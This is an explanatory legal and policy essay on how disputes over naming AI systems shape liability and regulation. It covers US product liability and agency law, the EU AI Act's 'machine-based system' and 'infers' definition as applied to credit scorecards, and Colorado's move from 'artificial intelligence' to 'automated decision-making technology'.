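# How disputes over what to call AI systems affect regulation, liability and risk perception

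## What a naming dispute is and how a name can matter in law

A naming dispute is a disagreement over which word to use for a system, its behaviour or its failure, where the choice may have consequences. Legislators, courts, companies and researchers disagree, for example, over whether a program is "artificial intelligence" (AI) or "software", whether it is an "agent" or a "tool", and whether a chatbot that invents a court case has "hallucinated" or just made an error. Some of these disputes are about taste, but money or legal duties may depend on others, and outsiders often can't easily tell whether they do.

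An employer might pay a vendor for access to a program that ranks job applicants. The employer uploads a job posting, and the program returns the candidates in order of score. People call programs like this software, AI, tools or agents, and all four names are defensible.

Calling a program "software" can affect whether someone it injures gets compensation from its maker, because American courts have been reluctant to treat software as a product, and makers of products face a stricter rule. The name "AI" matters wherever a legislature has passed a law for AI. The European Union's 2021 draft AI Act, for instance, covered "software" built with any of a list of techniques. *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission* (2021) criticised this definition as too broad. Under that draft, a vendor would have had to check how its engineers built the ranking program before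 knowing whether the law applied.

Whether a vendor of hiring software is called a tool provider or an agent matters when a rejected applicant alleges discrimination. Title VII, the main US federal law against discrimination at work, applies to employers and defines "employer" to include "any agent" of one. Chang (2026) argues in *Algorithm as Agent* that an applicant can therefore sue the vendor directly if the employer has handed over enough of the decision. On this view, a vendor whose program rejects people before any recruiter opens their file is an agent, while a vendor that supplies a candidate database with no scoring is a tool provider, and the applicant's claim is then against the employer. If the program only makes recommendations, Chang would look at whether recruiters ever overrule it.

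### Three ways a name can have effects

A name can determine who has to obey a law. Legislators give a term in a statute a statutory definition, a meaning for the purposes of that law that may differ from ordinary usage. The definition sets the law's regulatory scope, meaning the systems, people and uses its duties apply to. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) compared existing definitions of AI with the usual requirements for a legal definition and found the definitions vague and highly over-inclusive, and some also under-inclusive. Many compare AI with human intelligence, a concept that is itself disputed. So a legislature that wants to cover the ranking program can't rely on the word "AI" alone.

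A name can also place an AI system in a legal category much older than the system, such as "product", "service" or "agent". Each category has its own rules about who owes what to whom. A court can apply one of these categories without a new law if a lawyer persuades the judge that it fits.

Finally, a name can change how people judge risk, trust or blame. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of research on attributing human traits to these systems, argues that phrases like "thinking machine" shape people's expectations, and cites work in which metaphors influenced policy preferences. *Mind The Gap* (2026) argues that regulators describe AI systems as "reasoning" and "deciding" because they have no other vocabulary and because developers use the same words in their marketing. If so, the language that shapes public expectations can also influence legal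 definitions.

### Strict product liability and negligence

Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The injured person has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm. The standard of care for services often comes from a profession such as medicine or law, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame*.

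Under strict product liability, the claimant must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but need not show that the maker was careless. The defect can lie in the manufacture, the design or the instructions. Open Casebook, a collection of legal teaching materials, points out that products that work exactly as they should can still injure people. The maker is not strictly liable for those injuries. For example, if a driver crashes a car with no defect into a shop, neither the driver nor the shopkeeper has a claim against the carmaker under this rule.

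Product liability mostly compensates injury to people and damage to property, not lost job offers, so a hospital program is a better example here than the ranking program. Suppose it recommends ten times the right dose of a drug and a patient is harmed. In a negligence case, the lawyers would argue about how the developers tested the program and what they knew, while in a strict liability case they would argue about the program itself. But the patient can use the strict rule only if the program is a product.

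American courts often decide whether something is a product by using section 19 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, an influential summary of the law. Section 19, which Bexis (2023) quotes on the Drug and Device Law blog, defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially. Other items count when the context of their distribution and use is "sufficiently analogous" to that of tangible personal property, but services do not. Reed Smith's *Courts redefining software as product generates new risks* lists the usual reasons for not treating software as a product: it is intangible, companies often license it instead of selling it, and its failures look more like bad service than a manufacturing flaw. The American Law Institute reported on a New Jersey case in which a federal appeals court held that a piece of software was not a product under section 19.

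Reed Smith's lawyers think that line is beginning to blur. An essay in Lawfare proposes regulating AI much as the US regulates medicines, with review before sale and product liability afterwards. The essay concedes that this model assumes a "product" and that the traditional tests for what counts as one are inadequate.

A claimant who persuades a court to call software a "product" may gain less than it seems. Copies of a program are normally identical, so most software defects will be defects of design. The Third Restatement's test for a design defect is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, which is close to the negligence test of whether the designers took reasonable care.

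### Legal agents and software agents

"Agent" causes a different kind of trouble, because lawyers and computer scientists both use it as a technical term and mean different things.

In law, agency is a relationship between two persons, either of which may be a company. Both agree that one, the agent, will act on behalf of the other, the principal, and subject to the principal's control. The agent's acts can then bind the principal, even if the instructions were incomplete. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of a boss who tells an assistant to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, without saying how. The assistant picks a $150 courier over services costing $100 and $75, and likely had authority to do so because a reasonable person could have understood the instruction that way. The agent also owes the principal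 duties, above all loyalty, which means putting the principal's interests before the agent's own.

In computer science, an agent is roughly a program that perceives its surroundings and chooses the actions it expects to do best on some measure. In current usage, a software agent pursues a goal through several steps with little human direction. For example, it can book a holiday, whereas an older chatbot would have suggested an itinerary. This definition doesn't include consent or a duty of loyalty. Desai and Riedl write that agents in computer science are instruments that augment what we can do, whereas legal agency extends the principal's legal personality. They think equating the two is a mistake, partly because software with legal personhood could shield the people behind it from liability.

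Kleinberger (2011), a textbook on agency law, gives the traditional view that people and organisations can be legal agents but a machine or computer program cannot, even when it serves as an intermediary. According to Powell, the current Restatement of Agency treats computer programs as mere instrumentalities of whoever uses them. So a ranking program may be an agent in the engineering sense but not in the legal one, and the vendor may be the employer's legal agent whatever the program is like. The two senses are easy to confuse. Chang's essay argues that the agent is the vendor, a company that applicants can sue, but ends by saying that "the algorithm was always the agent".

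*The Language Labyrinth* (2023), a critique of AI terminology, plausibly explains how such slides happen. Specialists adopt a loose metaphor for convenience, it becomes a technical term, and people outside the field then take it more literally than the specialists intended.

### Renaming, redefinition and reclassification

When somebody "changes what they call" a system, any of three things may have happened, and they have quite different legal consequences.

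Renaming attaches a new word to the same definition. A legislature might replace "artificial intelligence" with "automated system" throughout a statute and leave the definition alone. If the old text covered the ranking program, the new text should too. Researchers also propose renamings. *The Language Labyrinth* offers replacements for central terms of the AI debate, and the overview of anthropomorphism mentions a proposal to call systems that imitate a particular person "AI Simulation of an Individual Mind".

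Redefinition keeps the term but changes its definition. The EU did this when it kept the term "AI system" but replaced "software" in the definition with "machine-based system". Redefinition is easy to miss because the term stays the same, even though the new definition may impose duties on more or fewer companies.

Reclassification moves a system to a different legal category without changing the system itself. In January 2026, plaintiffs sued Eightfold, whose software recommends job candidates, under credit-reporting law. Chang contrasts this approach with the agency theory that other plaintiffs had used against a hiring vendor under Title VII. If the court agrees with the plaintiffs in the Eightfold case, a different set of duties will apply to the same software.

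### Does the word decide, or the test behind it?

One reading of naming disputes is that words have effects of their own, so changing only the word would change some outcomes. The rival reading is that functional tests and facts decide the outcome whatever the word, so people who argue over names are wasting their time or are really arguing about something else.

The best reason to trust functional tests is that courts have long seen people choose labels to suit themselves. If a vendor could escape liability by writing "tool" into its contracts, every vendor would do it. Section 1.02 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency prevents this. Chang explains that calling a vendor an "independent contractor" in a contract does not settle whether it is an agent, because agency depends on whether its elements are present in fact. Chang also holds that what counts is who has the power to decide, regardless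 of whether an algorithm or a human does the screening. Similarly, the "sufficiently analogous" clause in the definition of a product directs judges to consider how people distribute and use the thing.

The best legal evidence that names matter is *Bond v. United States* (2014). A woman named Bond, seeking revenge on a romantic rival, spread irritating chemicals on the rival's doorknob and mailbox, and the rival suffered a thumb burn. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under a chemical weapons statute that defined "chemical weapon" extremely broadly. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to apply the statute. The majority reasoned that no ordinary speaker would call this a chemical weapon, and gave the term's ordinary meaning a "limiting role" in interpreting the statutory definition. The Court observed that, on the government's reading, a parent who considered poisoning the goldfish with vinegar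 would be committing a serious federal offence.

In *Can a town be a museum?* (2018), Garner put the question in general terms: is a defined term "an empty vessel" that the definition fills, or does it also keep its ordinary meaning? Garner, a lexicographer and law professor, generally prefers the second view, and cites a Connecticut court that required a "hand-held" scanner to be something a person could hold in the hand, although the definition contained no such requirement. *Bond* is not an isolated case, because Dorf (2014), in *Hate Crimes, Chemical Weapons, and the Persistence of Ordinary Language Concepts*, found the same issue in a federal appeal about hate crimes.

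Justice Scalia objected, however, that no earlier opinion of the Court had let ordinary meaning prevail over the unambiguous words of a definition. Marquette University Law School's *Bond v. United States* singles out this objection. The majority itself called the case unusual, and it relied on the treaty behind the statute and the balance between federal and state power as well as on the word's ordinary meaning.

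Still, *Bond* shows how changing only the name could matter. Suppose a statute on "artificial intelligence" has a definition broad enough to cover a spreadsheet that sorts applicants by years of experience. An American judge who follows *Bond* could say that nobody calls a spreadsheet artificial intelligence, and read the definition narrowly to exclude it. That argument would be much weaker if the statute used the same definition for the term "automated system".

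### How an experiment isolates the effect of a word

Researchers can test how a name affects members of the public more directly than court cases allow, since no court hears the same case twice with one noun changed. In a between-subjects framing experiment, each participant reads one version of a description, and the versions differ only in the word under study. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2022) used this design for systems that make or support decisions, randomly assigning each participant one term and keeping the rest of the text the same.

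Suppose half the participants in an experiment read that "artificial intelligence" ranks job applicants, half read that "a computer program" does, and all of them then rate their trust in the result. Let $Z=1$ for the first wording and $Z=0$ for the second, and let $Y$ be the rating. The word's average effect is the average of $Y(Z=1)-Y(Z=0)$, the difference between the ratings each person would give under the two wordings. Nobody can observe this difference for any one person, because each person sees only one wording. But random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in age, politics, interest in technology and everything else, so the difference between their mean ratings is an unbiased estimate of the average effect. Showing each person only one wording also keeps participants from noticing the comparison and adjusting their answers.

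The estimated effect of a name can be hard to interpret, because a label also shifts beliefs about things it does not mention, as Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) showed in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*. People who read that a country is "a democracy" also change their guess about where it is. Likewise, someone who reads "artificial intelligence" may picture a newer and more expensive program than someone who reads "computer program", and trust it more for that reason. These extra beliefs are not a problem if the experimenter only wants to know whether the word changes people's judgment, because they are part of the word's effect. Dafoe and colleagues put the old comparison of "welfare" with "assistance to the poor" in this category. But an experimenter who wants to know whether people blame a system more *because* they think it has intentions must check what else the word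 made them believe. Telling participants to consider the scenario in the abstract did not solve the problem when Dafoe and colleagues tried it. Spelling out background details helped, but only for those details and others closely tied to them.

Survey results may also differ from what happens outside the survey. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a guide for social scientists, cites research on voters and corrupt politicians in which survey experiments and field experiments in the same setting gave very different results. Names in particular may have smaller effects outside surveys. Langer and colleagues note that participants in this kind of research often learn almost nothing about the system except its name, so they have to rely on the name. A juror who has heard two weeks of testimony about how a ranking program works has much more information to use.

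## The EU AI Act: from "software" to "machine-based system"

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies that build or use what it defines as "AI systems". The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union, which represents the national governments, each wrote their own version and agreed on a common text in December 2023. Between the proposal and the agreed text, the definition of an AI system changed from "software" to "machine-based system". Much of the new wording came from the definition used by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

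Credit scoring is a good example for seeing what the rewriting changed. Lenders often use a scorecard, a table that gives each applicant points for facts such as income and late payments. Suppose two banks have scorecards with exactly the same points: 8 for an applicant who has never paid a bill more than 30 days late, −13 for one late payment and −29 for two or more. At one bank, a credit officer chose those numbers from experience. The other bank fitted them to the records of past borrowers by logistic regression, a statistical method that estimates the probability of default as

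$$P(\text{default}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_1x_1+\dots+w_dx_d+b)}}$$

Here $x_1,\dots,x_d$ are facts about the applicant. Analysts choose which facts to include, and the computer finds the weights $w_1,\dots,w_d$ and the constant $b$ that best match what past borrowers did. The bank then converts the weights into points.

An applicant gets the same score at either bank. Whether the scorecard is an AI system depends on who made it and on which text applies:

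| Text | Fitted scorecard | Hand-written scorecard |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | Yes | Arguable |
| Council position, December 2022 | Yes | No |
| Parliament position, June 2023 | Yes | Arguable |
| OECD definition, revised November 2023 | Yes | Arguable |
| Final Act, 2024 | Probably | No |
| Commission guidelines, 2025 | Contested | No |

### The Commission's list of techniques

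The OECD's first definition, from 2019, described a machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions" for objectives that humans have defined. *The legal concept of artificial intelligence* (Trincado Castán, 2024) points out that this definition avoided the disputed word "intelligence". The US Congress copied the definition into a federal statute in 2020.

The Commission kept the OECD's human-defined objectives and three outputs, and added "content" as a fourth output. But it replaced "machine-based system" with "software", and counted software as AI only if its developers had used at least one technique listed in Annex I. The list had three entries: machine learning, in which a program learns from data; logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems, which store the knowledge of human specialists; and "statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation,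 search and optimization methods".

A list of techniques looks narrower than the OECD's definition, and Trincado Castán thinks the Commission may have intended that. But the entry on statistics, search and optimisation made the list broad, because almost any program uses methods like these. That entry clearly covered the fitted scorecard. It was less clear whether the list covered the hand-written scorecard, which stores a specialist's knowledge but is much simpler than what engineers usually call an expert system.

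In the public consultation, the trade association DigitalEurope and companies including Intel and IBM complained that the definition was too broad. AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on automated decisions, found it too narrow and wanted the law to focus on algorithmic and automated decision-making. Other critics worried that a closed list would miss techniques not yet invented.

### The Council excludes ordinary software

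The national governments shared the companies' worry. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), which ministers approved on 6 December 2022, called for clear criteria to separate AI from "more classical software systems". The governments deleted Annex I, along with the Commission's power to update it, and limited the definition to machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches. BusinessEurope, a lobby group for employers, praised the Council's choice.

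The text still covered some statistical methods. A new recital (recitals are the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law) named logistic regression as an example of machine learning. Another recital excluded any system that uses "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". Together they made the fitted scorecard an AI system but not the hand-written one, which is a clearer answer for both than any later text has given.

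The Council also introduced the word "infer" into the draft, saying that an AI system should be able to infer how to achieve the objectives that humans give it.

### Parliament, the OECD and the final wording

Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023. It wanted a definition close to the work of international organisations, so it took "machine-based system" from the OECD and left out any list of techniques. The definition covered machine-based systems with some autonomy that generate outputs such as predictions or decisions, and did not require the system to infer anything. Under that wording alone, the hand-written scorecard would count as AI, because the computer works out the score without a clerk's help. But Parliament's recitals distinguished AI from simpler software by its capacity for learning, reasoning or modelling, and a scorecard with fixed points can hardly be said to do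 any of these.

In November 2023, while Parliament and the Council were still negotiating, the OECD revised its definition of an AI system. The OECD's *What is AI?* shows the changes. The member countries replaced "human-defined" before "objectives" with "explicit or implicit". A language model trained to imitate human writing, for example, may pick up objectives from its data that its engineers never wrote down and don't know about. The countries also added "content" to the list of outputs, and changed the description of a system that "makes" predictions to one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs".

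The fitted scorecard meets this test because the OECD counts deriving a model from data as part of inferring how to generate outputs. The hand-written scorecard arguably meets it too, because the OECD accepts that people can develop a model manually and that an AI system's objectives can be implicit in rules people wrote, such as a driving system's rule to stop at a red light. The OECD meant the definition to be inclusive, and expected that governments might need further criteria to narrow it for particular purposes.

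The EU narrowed its definition of an AI system when Parliament and the Council settled the remaining political questions between 6 and 8 December 2023. According to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), they brought the definition closer to the OECD's and used a recital to make clear that it did not cover simpler traditional software. That recital, now number 12, kept the Council's exclusion of systems that only execute rules written by people. So although the two definitions use almost the same words, the hand-written scorecard may be an AI system under the OECD's definition but is not one under the EU's.

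### Why "infers" decides most cases

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide the final definition, Article 3(1), into seven elements:

1. "A machine-based system" runs on hardware and software. The Commission includes quantum computers, and even biological systems if they compute.
2. The system must be "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". This excludes systems that people operate entirely by hand. A program that needs someone to type in the data still qualifies if it produces the output itself.
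3. It "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", which means learning while in use. Because of the word "may", a system that never changes after launch can qualify as well.
4. It works towards "explicit or implicit objectives". Developers can code an objective directly, for example as a cost to minimise, or it can emerge from the training data.
5. It "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs".
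6. The outputs include "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions".
7. They "can influence physical or virtual environments", so they have some effect outside the system.

The hand-written scorecard seems to meet every element except inference. It runs on a computer, calculates a score without further help, serves the bank's objective of avoiding bad loans, and produces a prediction that affects whether somebody gets a loan. It doesn't adapt, but the definition doesn't require it to. A payroll program or a tax calculator would also meet most of the elements.

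The Commission describes an autonomous system as one whose output a human has not "explicitly and exactly specified". In *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, Poretschkin and Naeven (2026) point out that autonomy in this sense is close to inference. One could argue that the system lacks autonomy because the credit officer specified every score in advance, but that largely repeats the question of whether it infers. If autonomy only means automation, ordinary software has it too.

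Replacing "software" with "machine-based system" therefore did very little by itself. Both scorecards are software, and both run on machines. The new term makes room for unusual hardware, but the inference test and the recital that explains it removed ordinary programs from the Act.

"Infer" has two meanings in recital 12. The first is the process of obtaining outputs, which happens when somebody uses the system, and in this sense a pocket calculator infers. The second is the capability to derive "models or algorithms, or both, from inputs or data", which mainly concerns how developers build the system. The Commission uses the second meaning to explain why Article 3(1) has "infers how to generate outputs" rather than "infers outputs". The bank with the fitted scorecard derived its points from data, whereas the credit officer at the other bank wrote them down.

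The distinction is less clear for other programs that contain rules defined by people. The Commission counts early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI, although doctors supplied the medical knowledge, because these systems reason from that knowledge to a conclusion about a particular patient. A scorecard only adds up points. But it's hard to say how much reasoning a program has to do before it is doing more than executing rules.

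The OECD and the European Commission define AI systems in nearly the same way but apply their definitions differently to chess programs. The OECD describes Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, as an AI system that found good moves by reasoning about the future course of the game. The Commission lists among its examples of systems outside the definition a chess program that looks ahead with the minimax algorithm and evaluates positions by heuristics, which is broadly how Deep Blue worked.

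### Logistic regression in the Commission's guidelines

The Act required the European Commission to publish guidelines on the definition. The Commission approved a draft on 6 February 2025, four days after the definition began to apply, and formally adopted the guidelines on 29 July. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation.

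Paragraph 42, the one that matters for credit scoring, excludes systems that improve mathematical optimisation, or that accelerate and approximate established methods "such as linear or logistic regression". The Commission reasons that these models can infer but "do not transcend 'basic data processing'". It adds that many years of established use may indicate that a system falls into this group. Lenders have long used regression scorecards, and their representatives told the Commission during its consultation that they doubted such models were AI.

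Poretschkin and Naeven find the paragraph confusing, with good reason. Under Recital 12, the capacity to infer goes beyond basic data processing, so no model should be able to infer without doing so. Also, a regression scorecard is the result of an optimisation method, as most machine learning models are, and does not improve or accelerate one.

The paper sets out two ways to read the Commission's guidelines. In the first, the Commission meant to exclude systems built on regression, because people choose the form of the equation and the data only supply the coefficients. In the second, fitting the coefficients is already a way of deriving a model from data, so a scorecard fitted this way is an AI system.

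The second reading probably fits the Act better. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes credit scoring, and it would be odd for legislators to list a use and then exempt one of its standard tools. The Commission's examples around paragraph 42 also concern other uses, such as machine learning that speeds up weather simulations or allocates satellite bandwidth. But a bank's lawyers could reasonably reply that the Council's draft named logistic regression as machine learning and the final text does not.

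Even a court that settled this question would leave another open, because "fitted by logistic regression" covers several ways of building a scorecard. Poretschkin and Naeven grade systems by how much the data determine:

- **Level 0:** people fix everything, as in the hand-written scorecard.
- **Level 1:** people choose the structure and the data set the numbers, as in plain logistic regression.
- **Level 2:** the data also select among options that people prepared, such as which facts about an applicant to use.
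- **Level 3:** the data build the structure itself, as when an algorithm grows a decision tree.
- **Level 4:** the data also determine how the system represents its input, as in neural networks.

They conclude that Level 0 is outside the Act and that Levels 3 and 4 are inside. Levels 1 and 2 are unclear.

To see what this means in practice, they built two scorecards from a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers, keeping 30% for testing. For one scorecard, a decision-tree algorithm divided income and other variables into brackets, and another automated procedure chose which variables to keep. For the other, the researchers drew the brackets and chose the variables themselves, using summary statistics. They set the points in both scorecards with logistic regression. The automated scorecard reaches Level 3 because an algorithm drew its brackets, while the manual one stays at Level 1.

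The automated and manual scorecards were nearly indistinguishable in use. For late payments, the automated scorecard gave 8, −13 and −28 points, and the manual one gave 8, −14 and −29. The automated scorecard had a 0.8517 probability of ranking a randomly chosen good borrower above a randomly chosen defaulter, compared with 0.8502 for the manual one.

If paragraph 42 is read as exempting plain regression, a lender could therefore take its scorecard out of the Act by having an employee redraw the brackets, with almost no loss of accuracy. Poretschkin and Naeven say that merging two similar brackets would not be enough, but that replacing the algorithm's brackets entirely would remove the capability to infer. Their grading assumes that the most data-driven step determines the level of the whole system, a rule that appears in neither the Act nor the guidelines. Without a similar rule, though,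 a lender could point to the plain regression at the end of the process and ignore the machine learning before it.

### "Foundation model" and "general-purpose AI model"

The negotiators also disagreed over what to call models like GPT-4. The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems largely by use, but GPT-4 has no single use. Genna (2024), in *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act*, recalls that the proposal did not precisely address such models and that the dispute over them could have derailed the agreement right up to the end.

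The Council's 2022 text defined a "general purpose AI system" as one that its provider intends to perform generally applicable functions, such as image or speech recognition, in many contexts. Some requirements for high-risk systems would also have applied to these systems, in a form to be settled later. Critics thought the definition far too broad. *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (2023) cites a survey in which 13% of EU start-ups were unsure whether their products fell under the definition.

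Parliament preferred "foundation model", a term from AI research for a model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Parliament's text would have required every provider of such a model to identify and reduce foreseeable risks before putting it on the market.

The final Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for a model that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. All providers of such models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, assess and mitigate risks, protect them against cyberattacks, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$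 floating-point operations, which are basic computer calculations. The Council had wanted $10^{26}$, and Parliament had at first wanted a threshold below $10^{25}$.

Providers of smaller models thus have lighter duties than Parliament had proposed because of the threshold, not the change of name from "foundation model" to "general-purpose AI model". If the negotiators had kept the old name and added the same threshold, the companies covered and their duties would be much the same. The two terms are also close in meaning. Fernandez Llorca, Gomez and colleagues, who studied the EU's choice of terms, concluded that a foundation model is best defined by its general-purpose capabilities.

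Replacing "system" with "model" had a larger effect. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) compares the Act's provisions and shows that models are components of AI systems but "do not constitute AI systems on their own". A company that trains a general-purpose model and sells access to it therefore has duties even if only its customers turn the model into products. These duties do not depend on Article 3(1), so the argument about logistic regression does not affect them.

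### Broad definition, narrow definition or risk categories

Supporters of a broad definition focus on the people affected by a decision. They argue that a rejected borrower is no better off if a credit officer set the scorecard's points than if a regression did. Trincado Castán reports the view that software and AI carry similar risks, so the law should focus on uses rather than algorithms. Some who hold this view proposed calling the law a "Software Act". A broad definition would also give lenders no reason to redraw scoring brackets by hand to avoid the law. Renda and Engler (2023), in *What's in a name?*, also wanted a broad definition, but with an AI Office that could tailor the rules to individual sectors and uses. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is similarly broad and covers all kinds of software.

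The usual argument for a narrow definition is the cost of compliance. Estimates run from about €5,000 to €400,000 per company, though Trincado Castán warns that their precision is controversial. The burden would be greatest for small companies, and banks and medical device makers already have their own regulators. A definition that is too broad can also cause problems in other laws that adopt it. The Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive would have used the AI Act's definition, and Colorado's legislators chose similar wording for a state law.

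A better argument is that learning from data creates particular problems. Nobody may be able to explain why a neural network rejected an applicant, and a model can absorb bias from its training data without anyone noticing. This is a good reason to treat a neural network differently from a hand-written scorecard. The argument is weaker for a scorecard fitted by logistic regression, because anyone can read its points. A fitted scorecard can still reproduce discrimination in past lending, but bias can also enter a hand-written one through the prejudices of the credit officer who wrote it.

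Some argue that the definition hardly matters, because the Act's risk categories decide who has duties. The Commission expects the "vast majority" of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act. An email filter, for example, can be an AI system without creating any duties for its developer. Lawyers at Linklaters, writing for Conventus Law, call the Act "inch wide; mile deep". They argue that the heavily regulated uses will often need technology sophisticated enough to be AI on any definition, and that the question is largely academic for all other uses.

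That seems right for most systems, but credit scoring is the exception. It is on the high-risk list, so a lender whose scorecard is an AI system may have extensive duties, including assessing its effects on fundamental rights. But the technology is old and simple, so the scorecard may not be an AI system. The same doubt could arise for other listed uses where simple tools are enough, such as recruitment, because the Commission excludes ordinary spreadsheets and programs that only filter or sort a database by fixed criteria.

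The 2026 amendments to the Act changed its categories but not its definition of an AI system. They came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows no change to the wording of Article 3(1). Legislators clarified the term "safety component", which helps determine which systems are high-risk. They also banned further practices and postponed the high-risk duties. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the duties for the uses in Annex III are delayed by 16 months, from August 2026 to December 2027. Lenders with regression scorecards have until then to work out whether the duties apply to them.

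## Colorado, California and New York City: from "artificial intelligence" to "automated decision-making"

Colorado was the first US state to pass a broad law on private companies' use of AI. *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered any "high-risk artificial intelligence system", and its definition of an AI system was close to the EU's. In May 2026, before the law took effect, the legislature replaced it with *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which regulates "automated decision-making technology" (ADMT). The new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

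Lawyers mostly describe the new law as narrower, but it is also arguably broader, because its central term no longer requires a system to use AI. Which description is right depends on whether one is comparing the technology the law defines, what triggers its duties, or the duties themselves.

### The technology: from inference to computation

Colorado's 2024 law defined an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers from the inputs the system receives how to generate outputs", as quoted in Business Law Today's *Colorado Enacts Law Regulating High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The 2026 law covers technology that "processes personal data and uses computation to generate output", such as a score or ranking, used to "make, guide, or assist a decision" about an individual. A program no longer has to infer anything to be covered. A hand-written credit scorecard, which the EU leaves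 out of its AI Act, is therefore automated decision-making technology (ADMT) in Colorado if a program applies it to loan applicants.

The new definition is narrower in other ways. It requires personal data, and it has a list of exclusions that includes calculators, databases and spell-checkers. The 2024 law had a similar list, but a marked-up copy by BSA (2024), a software industry group, shows that those exclusions did not apply if the technology made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one. The 2026 list has no such condition.

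One exclusion still depends on whether the technology is AI. The law excludes a spreadsheet only if a person has to analyse its contents and the spreadsheet relies on no machine learning or large AI model. So a credit officer who adds up the scorecard's points in a spreadsheet and thinks about the total is probably not using ADMT, but an online form that adds up the same points and declines the applicant is ADMT.

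The exclusions do not list programs that score people by fixed rules, so the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) overstates them when it describes them as removing a broad range of systems that lack machine learning. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft of the regulations under the new law, gives an example in which the technology makes a single comparison between two numbers, finding that a home buyer's income is above a $75,000 limit for a grant.

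In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce asked the department to confirm that "if-then" cutoff rules fall outside the law because such tools exercise no discretion of their own. If the department agreed, it would restore much of the distinction between AI and ordinary software that the legislature had removed.

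### The trigger: from "substantial factor" to "materially influence"

Both laws impose duties based on a program's role in decisions. Under the 2024 law, an AI system became high-risk when it made a "consequential decision" or was "a substantial factor in making" one. Consequential decisions include those about jobs, loans, housing and insurance. The 2026 law applies when ADMT is used to "materially influence" such a decision.

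The definition of "substantial factor" was less demanding than the term sounds. In a committee amendment, the Colorado General Assembly (2024) defined it as a factor that "assists in making, and is capable of altering the outcome of" a decision. According to Foley & Lardner's *Colorado Passes New AI Law to Protect Consumer Interactions* (2024), the final law kept both conditions and added a reference to factors that an AI system generates.

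To "materially influence" a decision, by contrast, the program's output must be a "non-de minimis factor" (more than a trivial one) and must also affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework to Replace* calls the new standard a higher bar, which is correct on the definitions, even though "non-de minimis" sounds easier to satisfy than "substantial". The old law required only that an output could change the outcome, while the new one requires some actual effect.

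Suppose a program ranks a job applicant 60th out of 87, and a recruiter who has seen the ranking rejects her for lacking a required licence. The ranking could have altered the outcome, so the 2024 law would have applied. Under the 2026 law, the employer can argue that the ranking had no effect because the recruiter would have rejected her without it.

The new law also exempts more kinds of decisions, including advertising, search, content moderation and fraud prevention. The conditions that trigger the law are therefore narrower than before, even though its definition of the technology is broader in one respect.

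### The duties that went, stayed and arrived

The largest change is in what companies have to do.

| Duty or rule | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Yes | No |
| Risk management programme and annual impact assessments | Yes | No |
| Documentation from developer to deployer | Yes | Yes |
| Notice to the person before the decision | Yes | Yes, and a public notice can be enough |
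| Explanation after an adverse decision | Yes | Yes, within 30 days |
| Correction of wrong personal data | Yes | Yes |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Rules for dividing fault between developer and deployer | No | Yes |
| 60 days to correct a violation | No | Usually, until 2030 |

The 2024 law centred on a duty of reasonable care. According to Plural's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a summary of the bill, developers had to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of discrimination. A developer that met certain requirements, such as giving deployers information about the system, was presumed to have taken reasonable care.

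Colorado's 2024 law already included an appeal with human review where technically feasible, although *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026), from the law firm Skadden, treats human review as a new right. The legislature added that the reviewer must have the authority to override the decision, consider the primary evidence and "not default to the system output".

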